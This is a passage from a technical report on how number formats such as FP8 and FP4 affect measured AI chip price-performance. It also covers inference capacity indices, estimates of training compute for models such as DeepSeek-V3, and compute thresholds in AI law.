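TPP partly corrects for the change of format. Measured in each chip's fastest format, the GB300 performs 7.6 times as many operations per second as the H100. Measured in the same format, it performs 2.5 times as many, so the change of format contributes a factor of three. TPP removes a factor of two, leaving a factor of 1.5.

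### Why other estimates differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured price-performance over a longer period, using 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They found that FLOP/s per dollar grew 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and 31.3% for 32-bit, or 49.7% and 39.6% with sparse rates.

It is tempting to match their 49.7% with Epoch's 49%, but the two have little in common.

| | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI (2026) |
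|---|---|---|
| Chips | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs | 24 chips from six companies |
| Weighting | Each model counts once | By spending |
| Period | 2007–2025 | 2023–2025 |
| Unit | 16-bit FLOP/s | Bit-operations per second |
| Price | At launch, not adjusted for inflation | Estimated price paid, in 2025 dollars |
| Growth a year, dense rates | 41% | 49% |

Epoch's 49% excludes sparsity, so the comparable figure from Del Sozzo and colleagues is 41%. Using unadjusted dollars, as they do, lowers Epoch's figure to 45%. Also rating the GB300 at 8 bits lowers it to about 37%, so these two changes in convention put Epoch's figure slightly below theirs instead of above it.

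Even then, the rates agree partly because the longer series includes the tenfold jump from FP16 hardware and tensor cores, which predates all of Epoch's rates since 2023. Without the 21% a year that the jump adds, the longer series' growth rate would fall from 41% to about 16%. This correction is rough because the 102 models aren't evenly spread over the years, but it suggests that computing per dollar grew unusually fast between 2023 and 2025.

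The same jump helps explain an older disagreement, between estimates of about 30% and 41% growth a year. The 30% figure is Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from data that kept number formats and tensor cores in separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues also object to giving consumer and seldom-used hardware as much weight as the chips that dominate the market. Pooling the core types could account for the whole gap, though the difference in samples must matter too.

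Their criticism about rarely used hardware partly applies to their own work. Each of the 102 models is one point in the regression, so an obscure variant of a 2013 card has as much influence as the H100. Epoch's weighting by sales fixes this, but reliable sales data go back only to 2023.

NVIDIA's flagships, its best chip of each year, gained speed faster than the full range, but their prices also rose faster, at 22.7% a year against 14.8%. As a result, their price-performance grew two to three percentage points more slowly.

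Del Sozzo and colleagues left FP8 and FP4 out of their trends, reasoning that rates in those formats follow the 16-bit rate. This was a reasonable simplification up to the B200, but it fails for the B300 in FP4 and for Rubin in both formats. A 16-bit series therefore now leaves out gains that some buyers can use.

### H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their total computing performance by that of one H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) reported that the world's AI chips had passed that total. The unit is useful because counting chips can mislead. According to Epoch AI's research page *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the newer TPUs were more powerful.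 The roughly 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The number of H100-equivalents in a data centre depends on the number format used for the conversion. A GB300 counts as 3.8 H100-equivalents by the TPP in Epoch's price series, but 2.5 by its 8-bit rate. For a data centre with 100,000 GB300s, the difference is 126,000 H100-equivalents.

H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic. The H200 does the same arithmetic as the H100 and counts as exactly one, although it reads its memory 43% faster. NVIDIA cut the H20's arithmetic rate to meet the export rules but left it with fast memory, so it counts as only 0.15 of an H100 even though it reads 4 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35. The H20 has by far the lowest performance per dollar in Epoch's series, about a third of the H100's. Yet at the series' implied price of about $12,000, it offers about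 2.5 times the H100's memory speed per dollar. For a company whose chips spend most of their time reading weights from memory, the H20 could be the better buy.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI has since built the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November. It compares chips at inference, which means running a finished model. The index keeps the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents (Nexithon Technologies, *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix*, 2026).

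On agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 by the index's measure, although the GB300's 8-bit arithmetic rate is only 2.5 times higher.

Much of this has to do with where the model's weights and intermediate results are stored. The chips keep intermediate results for all of each user's text so far, and in agentic work that text gets very long. A model with a trillion parameters in FP8 takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Eight B300s can hold it, with the weights taking up 125 of each GPU's 270 gigabytes. In a group of 72 B300s, the weights take up only 14 gigabytes per GPU, which leaves about 256 for intermediate results, 1.8 times as much as in the group of eight.

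With more users per chip, each weight read from memory also serves more requests. But spreading a model over many chips works only with fast links, because the chips have to pass results to each other at every step.

This is why two products with the same silicon can score differently. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives the GB300 NVL72, which links 72 GPUs, about 1.9 times the capacity per GPU of B300 servers that link eight. The GB300's 11% higher FP8 rate explains very little of the difference.

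Li's index uses modeled performance, so measured results are a useful check. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a benchmark of coding agents in which each GB300 served 57.5 agents at once and each H200 served 1.4, a 41-fold difference, even though the H200 has faster memory than the H100. This supports the claim that FLOP/s greatly understates the gain, but it doesn't confirm the figure of 25 because the workloads were different.

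The advantage of a larger group also depends on how fast each user wants an answer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost of running a large open-weight model in FP4 on both B300 products.

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | B300, cost per million tokens | GB300 NVL72, cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | $0.04 | $0.01 |
| 111 | $0.07 | $0.03 |
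| 151 | $0.12 | $0.18 |

The GB300 NVL72 is about four times as cost-efficient as the B300 at the lowest speed, but the B300 is 48% more cost-efficient at the highest. No single cost-efficiency ratio between the two can therefore be right for every buyer, even though their peak rates are nearly the same.

Serving more users at once raises a system's total output but slows it down for each user. Nexithon Technologies cites results for systems built on Rubin, which MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, published in November 2026. With five requests at a time, a system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929, but each user got only 32, and some waited more than nine seconds for the first token. An index of performance per dollar has to use one point in that range, and the choice is as much a convention as the choice of number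 format.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li also combined the index with Epoch's sales data and found that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counting FLOPs in a single format therefore understates the growth in capacity for agentic inference by a factor of nearly 1.8. Huang's law has the opposite error, because the change in format inflated the gain.

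Some improvements in performance per dollar don't appear on specification sheets. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by WEKA, which sells data storage, and Nebius, a cloud provider, on one server with eight B300s. They ran 512 coding sessions at once for eight hours, first with only the GPUs' own memory and then with a shared store for intermediate results. The store raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but the explanation is plausible. Without the store, 60% of the work of reading in text went on repeating calculations from earlier in the session, and a count of operations would have included those repeats.

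## Estimating the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a model trained in FP8

Analysts use peak rates to estimate training compute as well as price-performance. There are two standard methods for estimating training compute, and only one involves the number format. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, is a useful test of both because DeepSeek trained it mostly in FP8 and disclosed the model's size, the amount of training text and the chip-hours. Most developers of large models keep at least one of these secret.

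Counting the operations gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate from chip-hours can match this or come out twice as high, depending on whether the analyst's peak rate and utilisation refer to the same number format.

### Counting the operations

The first method is the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Four of the six are for the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that this pass does two calculations for each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs, and that each takes about as much compute as the forward pass, in which the model processes the text.

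DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only some of them. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of these plus one expert that all tokens share. About 37 billion parameters are active for any token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the total is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

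Counting all 671 billion parameters would make the result 18 times too high, a far bigger mistake than confusing two number formats.

DeepSeek's own count, published in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), is 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, slightly more than the 222 billion given by the rule of six. The rule counts only operations that involve parameters, so it leaves out the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the total is 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

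Both totals are for pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from general text. DeepSeek also used 119,000 GPU-hours to train the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning, according to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*. These two stages add less than 5% to the pre-training GPU-hours.

Epoch AI estimates that the main stage of the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 took another 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost a fifth of the pre-training total. In this stage, the model writes answers and learns from the ones that score well. Epoch AI counts eight FLOP per parameter per token here instead of the usual six, because DeepSeek-V3's way of comparing each token with earlier ones takes an unusual amount of arithmetic when the model generates text. Generation therefore takes four FLOP per parameter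 per token instead of two, and the backward pass adds the usual four. Epoch AI also had to guess how many questions the model answered at each step, and the true figure for this stage could easily be half as large.

These calculations don't adjust for number format. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, applies no multiplier for format, although it acknowledges that operations may be more valuable in some formats than in others. DeepSeek-V3's FP8 operations therefore count the same as the FP32 operations of a model from 2015.

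### Working from chip-hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between GPUs that NVIDIA made for China. Training took 3.7 days per trillion tokens, or about 55 days and 2.66 million GPU-hours in total.

At the BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that many GPU-hours. Training required 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 35%. At the FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 17%. Both percentages correspond to the same average speed, 343 teraFLOP/s of useful work per chip.

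Other analysts have published figures between these two. Epoch AI gets 23% because it assumes that DeepSeek used the PCIe version of the H800, which has an FP8 peak of 1,500 teraFLOP/s. The blog post *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* gets 20% by lowering a rounded FP8 peak of 2,000 teraFLOP/s to 1,700, because DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication.

| Peak rate used | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Utilisation |
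|---|---|---|
| BF16, server version | 989 | 35% |
| FP8, expansion-slot version | 1,500 | 23% |
| FP8, server version without the communication blocks | 1,700 | 20% |
| FP8, server version | 1,979 | 17% |

The Next Platform presumes that DeepSeek had the server version, which it describes as identical to the H100 apart from a cap on FP64. The chip's 132 processing blocks support this, since the expansion-slot H100 has only 114. If so, the correct utilisation by the rule of six is 17% of the full FP8 peak. The higher operation count from Zhao and colleagues raises it to 19%, or 39% of the BF16 peak.

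The FP8 peak is slightly too high a ceiling for this run. Zhao and colleagues describe the training as mixed-precision, computing some parts of the model in wider formats, where the chip is slower.

### How the estimate doubles

If DeepSeek had disclosed only the GPU-hours and the use of FP8, an analyst might have multiplied those hours by the GPU's peak FP8 throughput and a typical utilisation of 35%. The result would have been 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the correct figure.

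Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation. With the BF16 peak, that range gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which includes the correct answer. With the FP8 peak, it gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the lowest value is 70% too high.

These typical rates come largely from 16-bit training. In its earlier guide, Epoch AI recommended assuming 30% utilisation for large language models, citing runs that ranged from about 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Those runs took place before any NVIDIA chip supported FP8. Newer evidence is scarce. For one analysis of training compute, Epoch AI found utilisation estimates for only 22 models.

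An FP8 run usually can't use as large a share of its chips' peak throughput as a higher-precision run, because the narrower format speeds up the multiplications but not everything else. Much of the rest is communication, especially in a mixture-of-experts model, where chips send tokens to experts on other chips. Epoch AI calculates that delivering DeepSeek-V3's tokens to their experts in the forward pass alone would involve about 10²⁰ bytes. Over the links between servers, this would take more than 11 days of a 55-day run. Returning the results and then doing the backward pass would multiply that time, possibly to longer than the entire run.

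DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by communicating and calculating at the same time, and by keeping more of the traffic on the faster links inside each server. Still, the chips had plenty to do besides arithmetic. (On newer chips, PyTorch reports up to 41% faster DeepSeek-V3 training from an 8-bit format and better communication software together, although the format alone doubles the peak.)

The same mismatch has the opposite effect on cost estimates, making them too low. To estimate Chinese developers' training costs, Epoch AI divides a model's FLOP by the GPU's peak rate times utilisation to get GPU-hours, then multiplies by the price of a GPU-hour. At $2 an hour, using the BF16 peak and 35% utilisation gives $5.3 million for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which agrees with the reported GPU-hours. Using the FP8 peak with the same utilisation would give $2.6 million. Epoch AI uses the H800's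 BF16 peak unless a developer specifically reports FP8, and assumes 15% to 35% utilisation, a range that includes DeepSeek-V3's utilisation calculated against either peak.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the company reached 390 teraFLOP/s per GPU while pre-training Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. If these were H100s, utilisation was 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak, both close to DeepSeek's figures.

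Behemoth is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 288 billion active parameters. Meta reports more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion of them, it needed about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 32,000 GPUs 48 days at the reported speed. An analyst who knew only the number of GPUs and days, and assumed 40% of the FP8 peak, would get 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Meta had reached similar speeds without FP8. Lockwood's *Llama 3.1* quotes a conference talk that reported 380 to 430 teraFLOP/s per GPU for the previous generation, which Meta trained in BF16. Llama 3.1 isn't a mixture-of-experts model, and it trained on at most half as many GPUs, so high speeds per chip were easier to reach. The comparison can't isolate the effect of FP8, but it shows that a run in FP8 isn't necessarily faster per chip than an earlier one in BF16.

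For now, the safest approach may be to use the BF16 peak and a utilisation of 30% to 50% for large H100 runs, even if the developer used FP8. This would have worked for both DeepSeek-V3 and Behemoth. But two runs are not much evidence, and the method will underestimate training compute if developers get better at using FP8 hardware.

### Models whose developers don't report the format

For a closed model, analysts often don't know how many parameters or tokens were used, so they can't count the operations. They have to estimate compute from what they know about the chips, the training time and the number format. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

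The format is often a guess as well. Epoch AI's worked example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took about 2,500 V100-days to train. OpenAI's announcement didn't give a format. Epoch AI assumed FP16 because a large company had trained the model in 2020. Using the tensor-core peak of 125 teraFLOP/s and 30% utilisation, it estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. If it had assumed FP32 on general-purpose cores, its estimate would have been 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth as much.

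Epoch AI's older guide makes such assumptions explicit. It recommends assuming FP32 for most work before 2019, and the fastest 16-bit format for large models trained by companies, which have engineers to optimise the training. Epoch AI also asked a few PhD students, and most said they made no particular effort to optimise theirs.

Epoch AI rates a compute estimate "confident" if the true value is probably within a factor of three, "likely" if within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if within a factor of about 31. It rates its estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports of the training run, as speculative. A twofold error from the number format looks minor compared with these ranges.

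Pairing the FP8 peak with 16-bit utilisation matters more for trends. An analyst who is unsure how long runs lasted may guess too high for one model and too low for the next, so the errors partly cancel out. But if developers move to FP8 and analysts keep using 16-bit utilisation with the FP8 peak, all the newer estimates will be too high. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for the largest models grew about 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, mistakenly doubling the newer estimates would look like an extra six months of growth.

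### How quickly developers adopt a new format

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) looked for the training format of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and found it for only 272.

The researchers wrote a script that searched each model's technical report and public code for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision", and kept the 3,000 characters on either side of each match. A language model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the evidence and chose a label for the number format. It gave technical reports priority over code, because developers might have changed the code after training. The researchers checked the labels against 194 that they had assigned by hand and found eight errors. They repeated the analysis on a larger set of more than 1,500 models, found the format for 570 of them, and saw very similar trends.

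Both FP16 and BF16 gained some early users in their first two years, were used in half of the models by about the third year, and became the default within five. Epoch AI projects from this pattern that FP8 could be standard by around 2028 and that 4-bit training might follow.

The projection seems to count its four years to 2028 from 2024, when developers began using FP8 and DeepSeek-V3 came out, rather than from 2022, when the H100 first offered the format. Meta's Behemoth, announced in April 2025, also fits the early part of the pattern.

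Two past cycles are weak evidence for a forecast, and BF16 is a poor precedent for FP8. BF16 replaced another 16-bit format that runs at the same speed on an A100, so developers adopted it mainly because its greater range makes training more stable. FP8 offers a higher peak rate in exchange for less precision.

The missing models may also bias the results. Epoch AI notes that developers of many recent high-profile models have published few training details, and that early adopters of a format tend to train unusually large models, often in the top tenth of their year by compute. If closed developers switched to FP8 early, the public record would show the change late, and FP8 could be most likely in the models whose format is least documented.

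### Comparing clusters across formats

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and had to choose a number format for rating them. Over that period, training moved from 32 bits to 16 and, in some cases, to 8. They considered rating each system in the fastest of these formats it supported, but this would have overstated the computing power of early systems that supported 8-bit arithmetic before developers commonly trained with it. Any forecast based on those ratings would also have assumed that formats will keep shrinking.

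They used 16-bit rates instead, which were available for 92% of the systems, and acknowledged that this leaves out the gains from narrower formats. For the ten leading systems at any time, the choice barely affected overall growth but changed where the growth seemed to come from.

| Growth per year, 2019 to March 2025 | 16-bit rate | Fastest of 32, 16 and 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Total performance | 2.54-fold | 2.55-fold |
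| Number of chips | 1.60-fold | 1.46-fold |
| Performance per chip | 1.60-fold | 1.77-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.36-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold | 1.51-fold |

The choice of format changes which clusters rank as leading, although it doesn't change how many chips each cluster has. Ranking by the fastest format favours clusters with newer chips, so the same total growth comes from fewer but faster chips. Over five years, the two growth rates for performance per dollar would compound to 4.7-fold and 7.9-fold gains.

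The choice has a bigger effect on comparisons between countries. Pilz and colleagues count 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of nearly eight to one. They calculate these by dividing each system's rate in the narrowest format it supports by the H100's 8-bit rate. They also give 16-bit totals for the same systems, 9.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a ratio of less than five to one. A chip with no faster 8-bit mode counts for half as many H100-equivalents as it would if both chips were compared at 16 bits, and China's systems probably include more of these chips. Some of the gap could also reflect missing data, since Chinese announcements often leave out the chip type or the format.

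Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs. To calculate the requirement, they divided a run's FLOP by its duration and assumed 40% utilisation. They compared this with the clusters' peak performance in their fastest format, because they didn't know which formats the developers had used. For DeepSeek-V3, this method gives a required peak of 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. DeepSeek's cluster had an FP8 peak of 4.1 × 10¹⁸, so it would appear 2.3 times as large as necessary, even though the run occupied all of it. The cluster's BF16 peak was 2.0 × 10¹⁸, much closer to the requirement.

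### Legal thresholds

The two best-known training-compute thresholds in AI law count operations without weighting them by format. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It defines these as any mathematical operations or assignments involving floating-point numbers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" and includes later fine-tuning. Both laws therefore count an FP4 multiplication the same as an FP64 one, unlike the US export rules, which multiply operations by bits. Read literally, training in 8-bit integers would count in California but not in the EU. A faster format can make it cheaper to reach a threshold. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶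 by 2030. When outsiders estimate a model's training compute, their choice of peak rate can change which laws appear to cover it. At 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Behemoth is above the EU's threshold and below California's, but the mistaken estimate of 1.05 × 10²⁶ would put it above both.

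## Training in FP4: advertised and measured speed

NVIDIA lists a dense peak of 2,500 teraFLOP/s in BF16, 5,000 in FP8 and 10,000 in FP4 for each GPU in a GB200 system. When NVIDIA trained a small language model in FP4, the run was only 1.59 times as fast as in BF16, although the listed peak is four times as high.

### NVIDIA's test on the GB200

NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* compares four ways of training Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each run used sequences of 8,192 tokens and updated the model once every 128 sequences.

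| Format | Layers left in BF16 | Sequences per GPU at once | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Speed-up | Utilisation of the format's own peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | all | 2 | 1,165 | 1.00 | 46.6% |
| FP8, one scale per tensor | first and last | 2 | 1,547 | 1.33 | 30.9% |
| MXFP8 | none listed | 2 | 1,540 | 1.32 | 30.8% |
| NVFP4 | last four | 4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 18.5% |

The NVFP4 run differs from the others in more than its format. Narrower numbers take up less memory, so each GPU could process four sequences at once instead of two, which NVIDIA says directly improved throughput. But NVIDIA kept the last four layers in BF16 because training failed when every layer used NVFP4.

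NVIDIA sells the chip, wrote the training software, chose the settings and measured the speeds, so these results are probably close to the best a user could get at the time.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part takes, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose half of the BF16 run's time goes to matrix multiplications that speed up with the format. Doubling their speed makes the whole run 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the run 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times as fast. Even if they took no time, the run would be only twice as fast.

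The match with the measured 1.33 and 1.59 is partly luck. If the matrix work is spread evenly over the 32 layers, leaving two of them in BF16 lowers the FP8 prediction to 1.31, and leaving four lowers the NVFP4 prediction to 1.49. The larger batch on each GPU may explain why NVFP4 still measured 1.59.

NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Pretraining with Megatron Bridge* reports that, with the batch kept the same, Llama 3.1 8B trained on a single GB300 at 1,399 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 2,347 in NVFP4, which is 1.68 times as fast. The GB300's FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak. If half of the BF16 training time sped up by that factor and the other half didn't change, training would be 1.71 times as fast.

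Amdahl's law can't show whether half of the time shrank by the full factor. The speed-up would also have been 1.59 if the work that took 70% of the time had run 2.1 times faster. This second case may be closer to the truth, since matrix multiplications rarely reach their peak rate. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) reports that even FP4 multiplications timed on their own fell short of the peak, because of limits on power and heat and because of the shapes of the matrices.

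Counting operations gives a firmer limit. At this sequence length, Llama 3 8B needs about 51 billion FLOP per token. About 42 billion are for the layers' weight matrices, 6 billion for attention (the step that compares each token with earlier ones), and 3 billion for the output layer, which scores every possible next token. If attention and the output layer stayed in BF16, only 71% of the operations in NVIDIA's test used FP4. Even with every circuit at its peak rate, the run would then have been 2.1 times as fast as a BF16 run at its own peak, rather than four times.

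### Where the rest of the time goes

Panferov and colleagues, who work at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Red Hat, timed each operation while training a model of 1.1 billion parameters in NVFP4. They used one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. Adding their forward and backward passes together gives these shares:

| Operation | Share of time |
|---|---|
| FP4 matrix multiplication | 22% |
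| Attention | 20% |
| Output layer | 15% |
| Normalisation | 14% |
| Converting and scaling numbers | 13% |
| Activation function | 6% |
| Everything else | 10% |

Normalisation rescales the results between layers to keep them in a steady range. It takes little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read and write every number, so memory speed limits how fast it runs and faster tensor cores don't help.

Converting values to FP4 is extra work that a BF16 run doesn't have. The GPU has to calculate a scale for each block and round the values, often twice, because the backward pass uses the same matrices transposed. NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8* explains that a block-scaled matrix and its transpose don't contain the same rounded numbers, so the GPU has to calculate the transpose from the original values. In the RTX 5090 run, conversion took about 60% as long as the FP4 multiplications, and none of that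 work counts as useful FLOP.

The run was 1.85 times as fast as in BF16, although the chip's FP4 peak is eight times its BF16 peak. Larger models usually benefit more, because matrix multiplication grows faster than the other work as layers get wider. On a server with eight B200s, Panferov and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.48 times for a model with 3.3 billion parameters, 1.59 times for 7.1 billion and 1.68 times for 11 billion. They call these gains disappointingly small next to the theoretical factor of four, but in line with NVIDIA's figures. Their measurements are the best outside check on NVIDIA's test, though two NVIDIA employees advised on the paper.

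Some of the overhead comes from measures that keep FP4 training stable. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing two of them raised throughput by 21% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GB200. The two were a transform that mixes neighbouring values to spread out outliers before rounding, and the use of BF16 for 16 of the 112 weight matrices. Each step in the test processed only about 1,000 tokens, so fixed overheads probably mattered more than they would in a normal run.

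Developers can speed up attention separately. NVIDIA reports that in the November 2025 round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, switching the inputs of attention from BF16 to FP8 made that step up to 1.3 times faster and the whole run 5% faster. By Amdahl's law, attention must have taken about a fifth of the run time before the switch.

Tests on one GPU leave out communication between chips, which can affect training speed more than the factors above. NVIDIA's *Performance Summary*, a set of benchmark tables updated with its training software, includes both the GB300 and the B300. The GB300 was 11% faster than the B300 when training a 30-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs in MXFP8, which exactly matches the difference in their peak FP8 speeds. It was 79% faster when training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, and most of that gap probably comes from its fast links, which connect more GPUs.

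Memory traffic also shrinks by less than the reduction in bit width, because the optimizer keeps a master copy of the weights and running averages of past gradients in FP32 even when the multiplications use FP4. In the single-GB300 test, NVFP4 reduced peak memory use by only 6%.

### Faster runs with lower utilisation

In the GB200 test, utilisation fell from 46.6% in BF16 to 18.5% in NVFP4, the lowest of the four runs. But the NVFP4 run needed 37% fewer GPU-hours than the BF16 run to process the same text. Measured against the BF16 peak, its utilisation was 74%.

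An analyst who applied the 46.6% from the BF16 run to the FP4 peak would expect 4,660 teraFLOP/s, 2.5 times the measured speed. An estimate of training compute from chip-hours would be too high by the same factor. For DeepSeek-V3, the equivalent mistake with FP8 doubled the estimate, so the error grows as formats get narrower.

Measured teraFLOP/s can also depend on which operations are counted. An older edition of the *Performance Summary* lists Llama 3 8B on the B200 at 1,745 teraFLOP/s in FP8, with the same batch and sequence length as the GB200 test. This would make the B200 13% faster than the GB200, despite its lower peak. But dividing that figure by the table's tokens per second gives 57.9 billion FLOP per token, while the same division gives 51.5 billion in a newer edition that covers the GB300. The difference matches the arithmetic needed to compare each token with later ones. Language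 models don't use those comparisons, and apparently only the older edition counted them. By the newer count, the B200 reached 1,551 teraFLOP/s, almost the same as the GB200's 1,547. Comparing tokens per second avoids this problem when the model and sequence length are the same.

### Gains from the format, the chip and the software

NVIDIA has also trained Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, on 256 GPUs of each type. The results, in teraFLOP/s per GPU, show the effect of the format separately from that of the chip.

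| | FP8 | NVFP4 | Measured gain from format | Gain in peak from format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 2,129 | 2,944 | 1.38 | 2 |
| GB300 | 2,646 | 3,575 | 1.35 | 3 |
| Measured gain from chip | 1.24 | 1.21 | | |
| Gain in peak from chip | 1 | 1.5 | | |

The GB300's extra FP4 hardware made no visible difference here. The chip was 24% faster than the GB200 in FP8, where their peak speeds are equal, and 21% faster in NVFP4, where its peak is 50% higher. Writing about the June 2026 MLPerf round, NVIDIA attributes the GB300's training lead to more memory and a larger power budget. More memory lets developers split a model over fewer GPUs, which then spend less time waiting for each other.

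The extra hardware did seem to help with Llama 3 70B. Another edition of the *Performance Summary* shows the GB300 ahead by 24% in MXFP8 and 51% in NVFP4 on that model, so the benefit depends on the model and how the GPUs divide the work.

NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* reports a larger speedup. In the MLPerf test for Llama 3.1 405B, 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs (the type in the GB300) finished in 64.6 minutes using NVFP4, 1.9 times as fast as 512 Blackwell GPUs using FP8 in the previous round. In the table above, changing both the chip and the format gives a speedup of 1.68 times. The remaining factor of 1.13 probably reflects better software and differences between the two tests.

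MLPerf also offers a comparison on one type of chip. NVIDIA's speed per Blackwell GPU rose 42% between the same two rounds, from NVFP4 and better software together. Dividing 1.9 by 1.42 leaves 1.34 for the newer chip, somewhat more than in the table. Either way, the format accounts for less than half of the extra speed in NVIDIA's claim. (MLPerf times how long a model takes to reach a set accuracy, so any extra steps that NVFP4 requires are already in these results. NVIDIA ran the last few steps in FP8 to improve accuracy.)

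The split between chip and format looks quite different over a longer period. On Llama 3.1 405B, the GB300 in NVFP4 was 4.3 times as fast as the H100 in FP8, which reached 822 teraFLOP/s. The newer chip contributed a factor of 3.2, measured in FP8 on both, and the format contributed 1.35. The peak rates imply 2.5 from the chip and 3 from the format. They overstate the format's contribution to training speed and understate the chip's because they leave out software, memory capacity and the links between GPUs.

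The H100's 822 teraFLOP/s is 83% of its BF16 peak. Assuming that a run achieves 30% to 50% of that peak gave reasonable estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Behemoth, but it would badly underestimate the throughput of a run as well tuned as this one.

Software can matter about as much as the format. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V3's training speed on the GB300 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s in three months, with no change to the chip. Among other things, programmers removed points where the GPUs had to wait for a CPU and overlapped more communication with calculation.

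### Large models and newer chips

NVIDIA has used NVFP4 for a full-scale training run as well as for benchmarks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, that the company trained on 20 trillion tokens. The run used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice DeepSeek-V3's pre-training total. NVIDIA kept the last 16 of the model's 108 layers in higher precision, along with the matrices that feed attention and several other parts.

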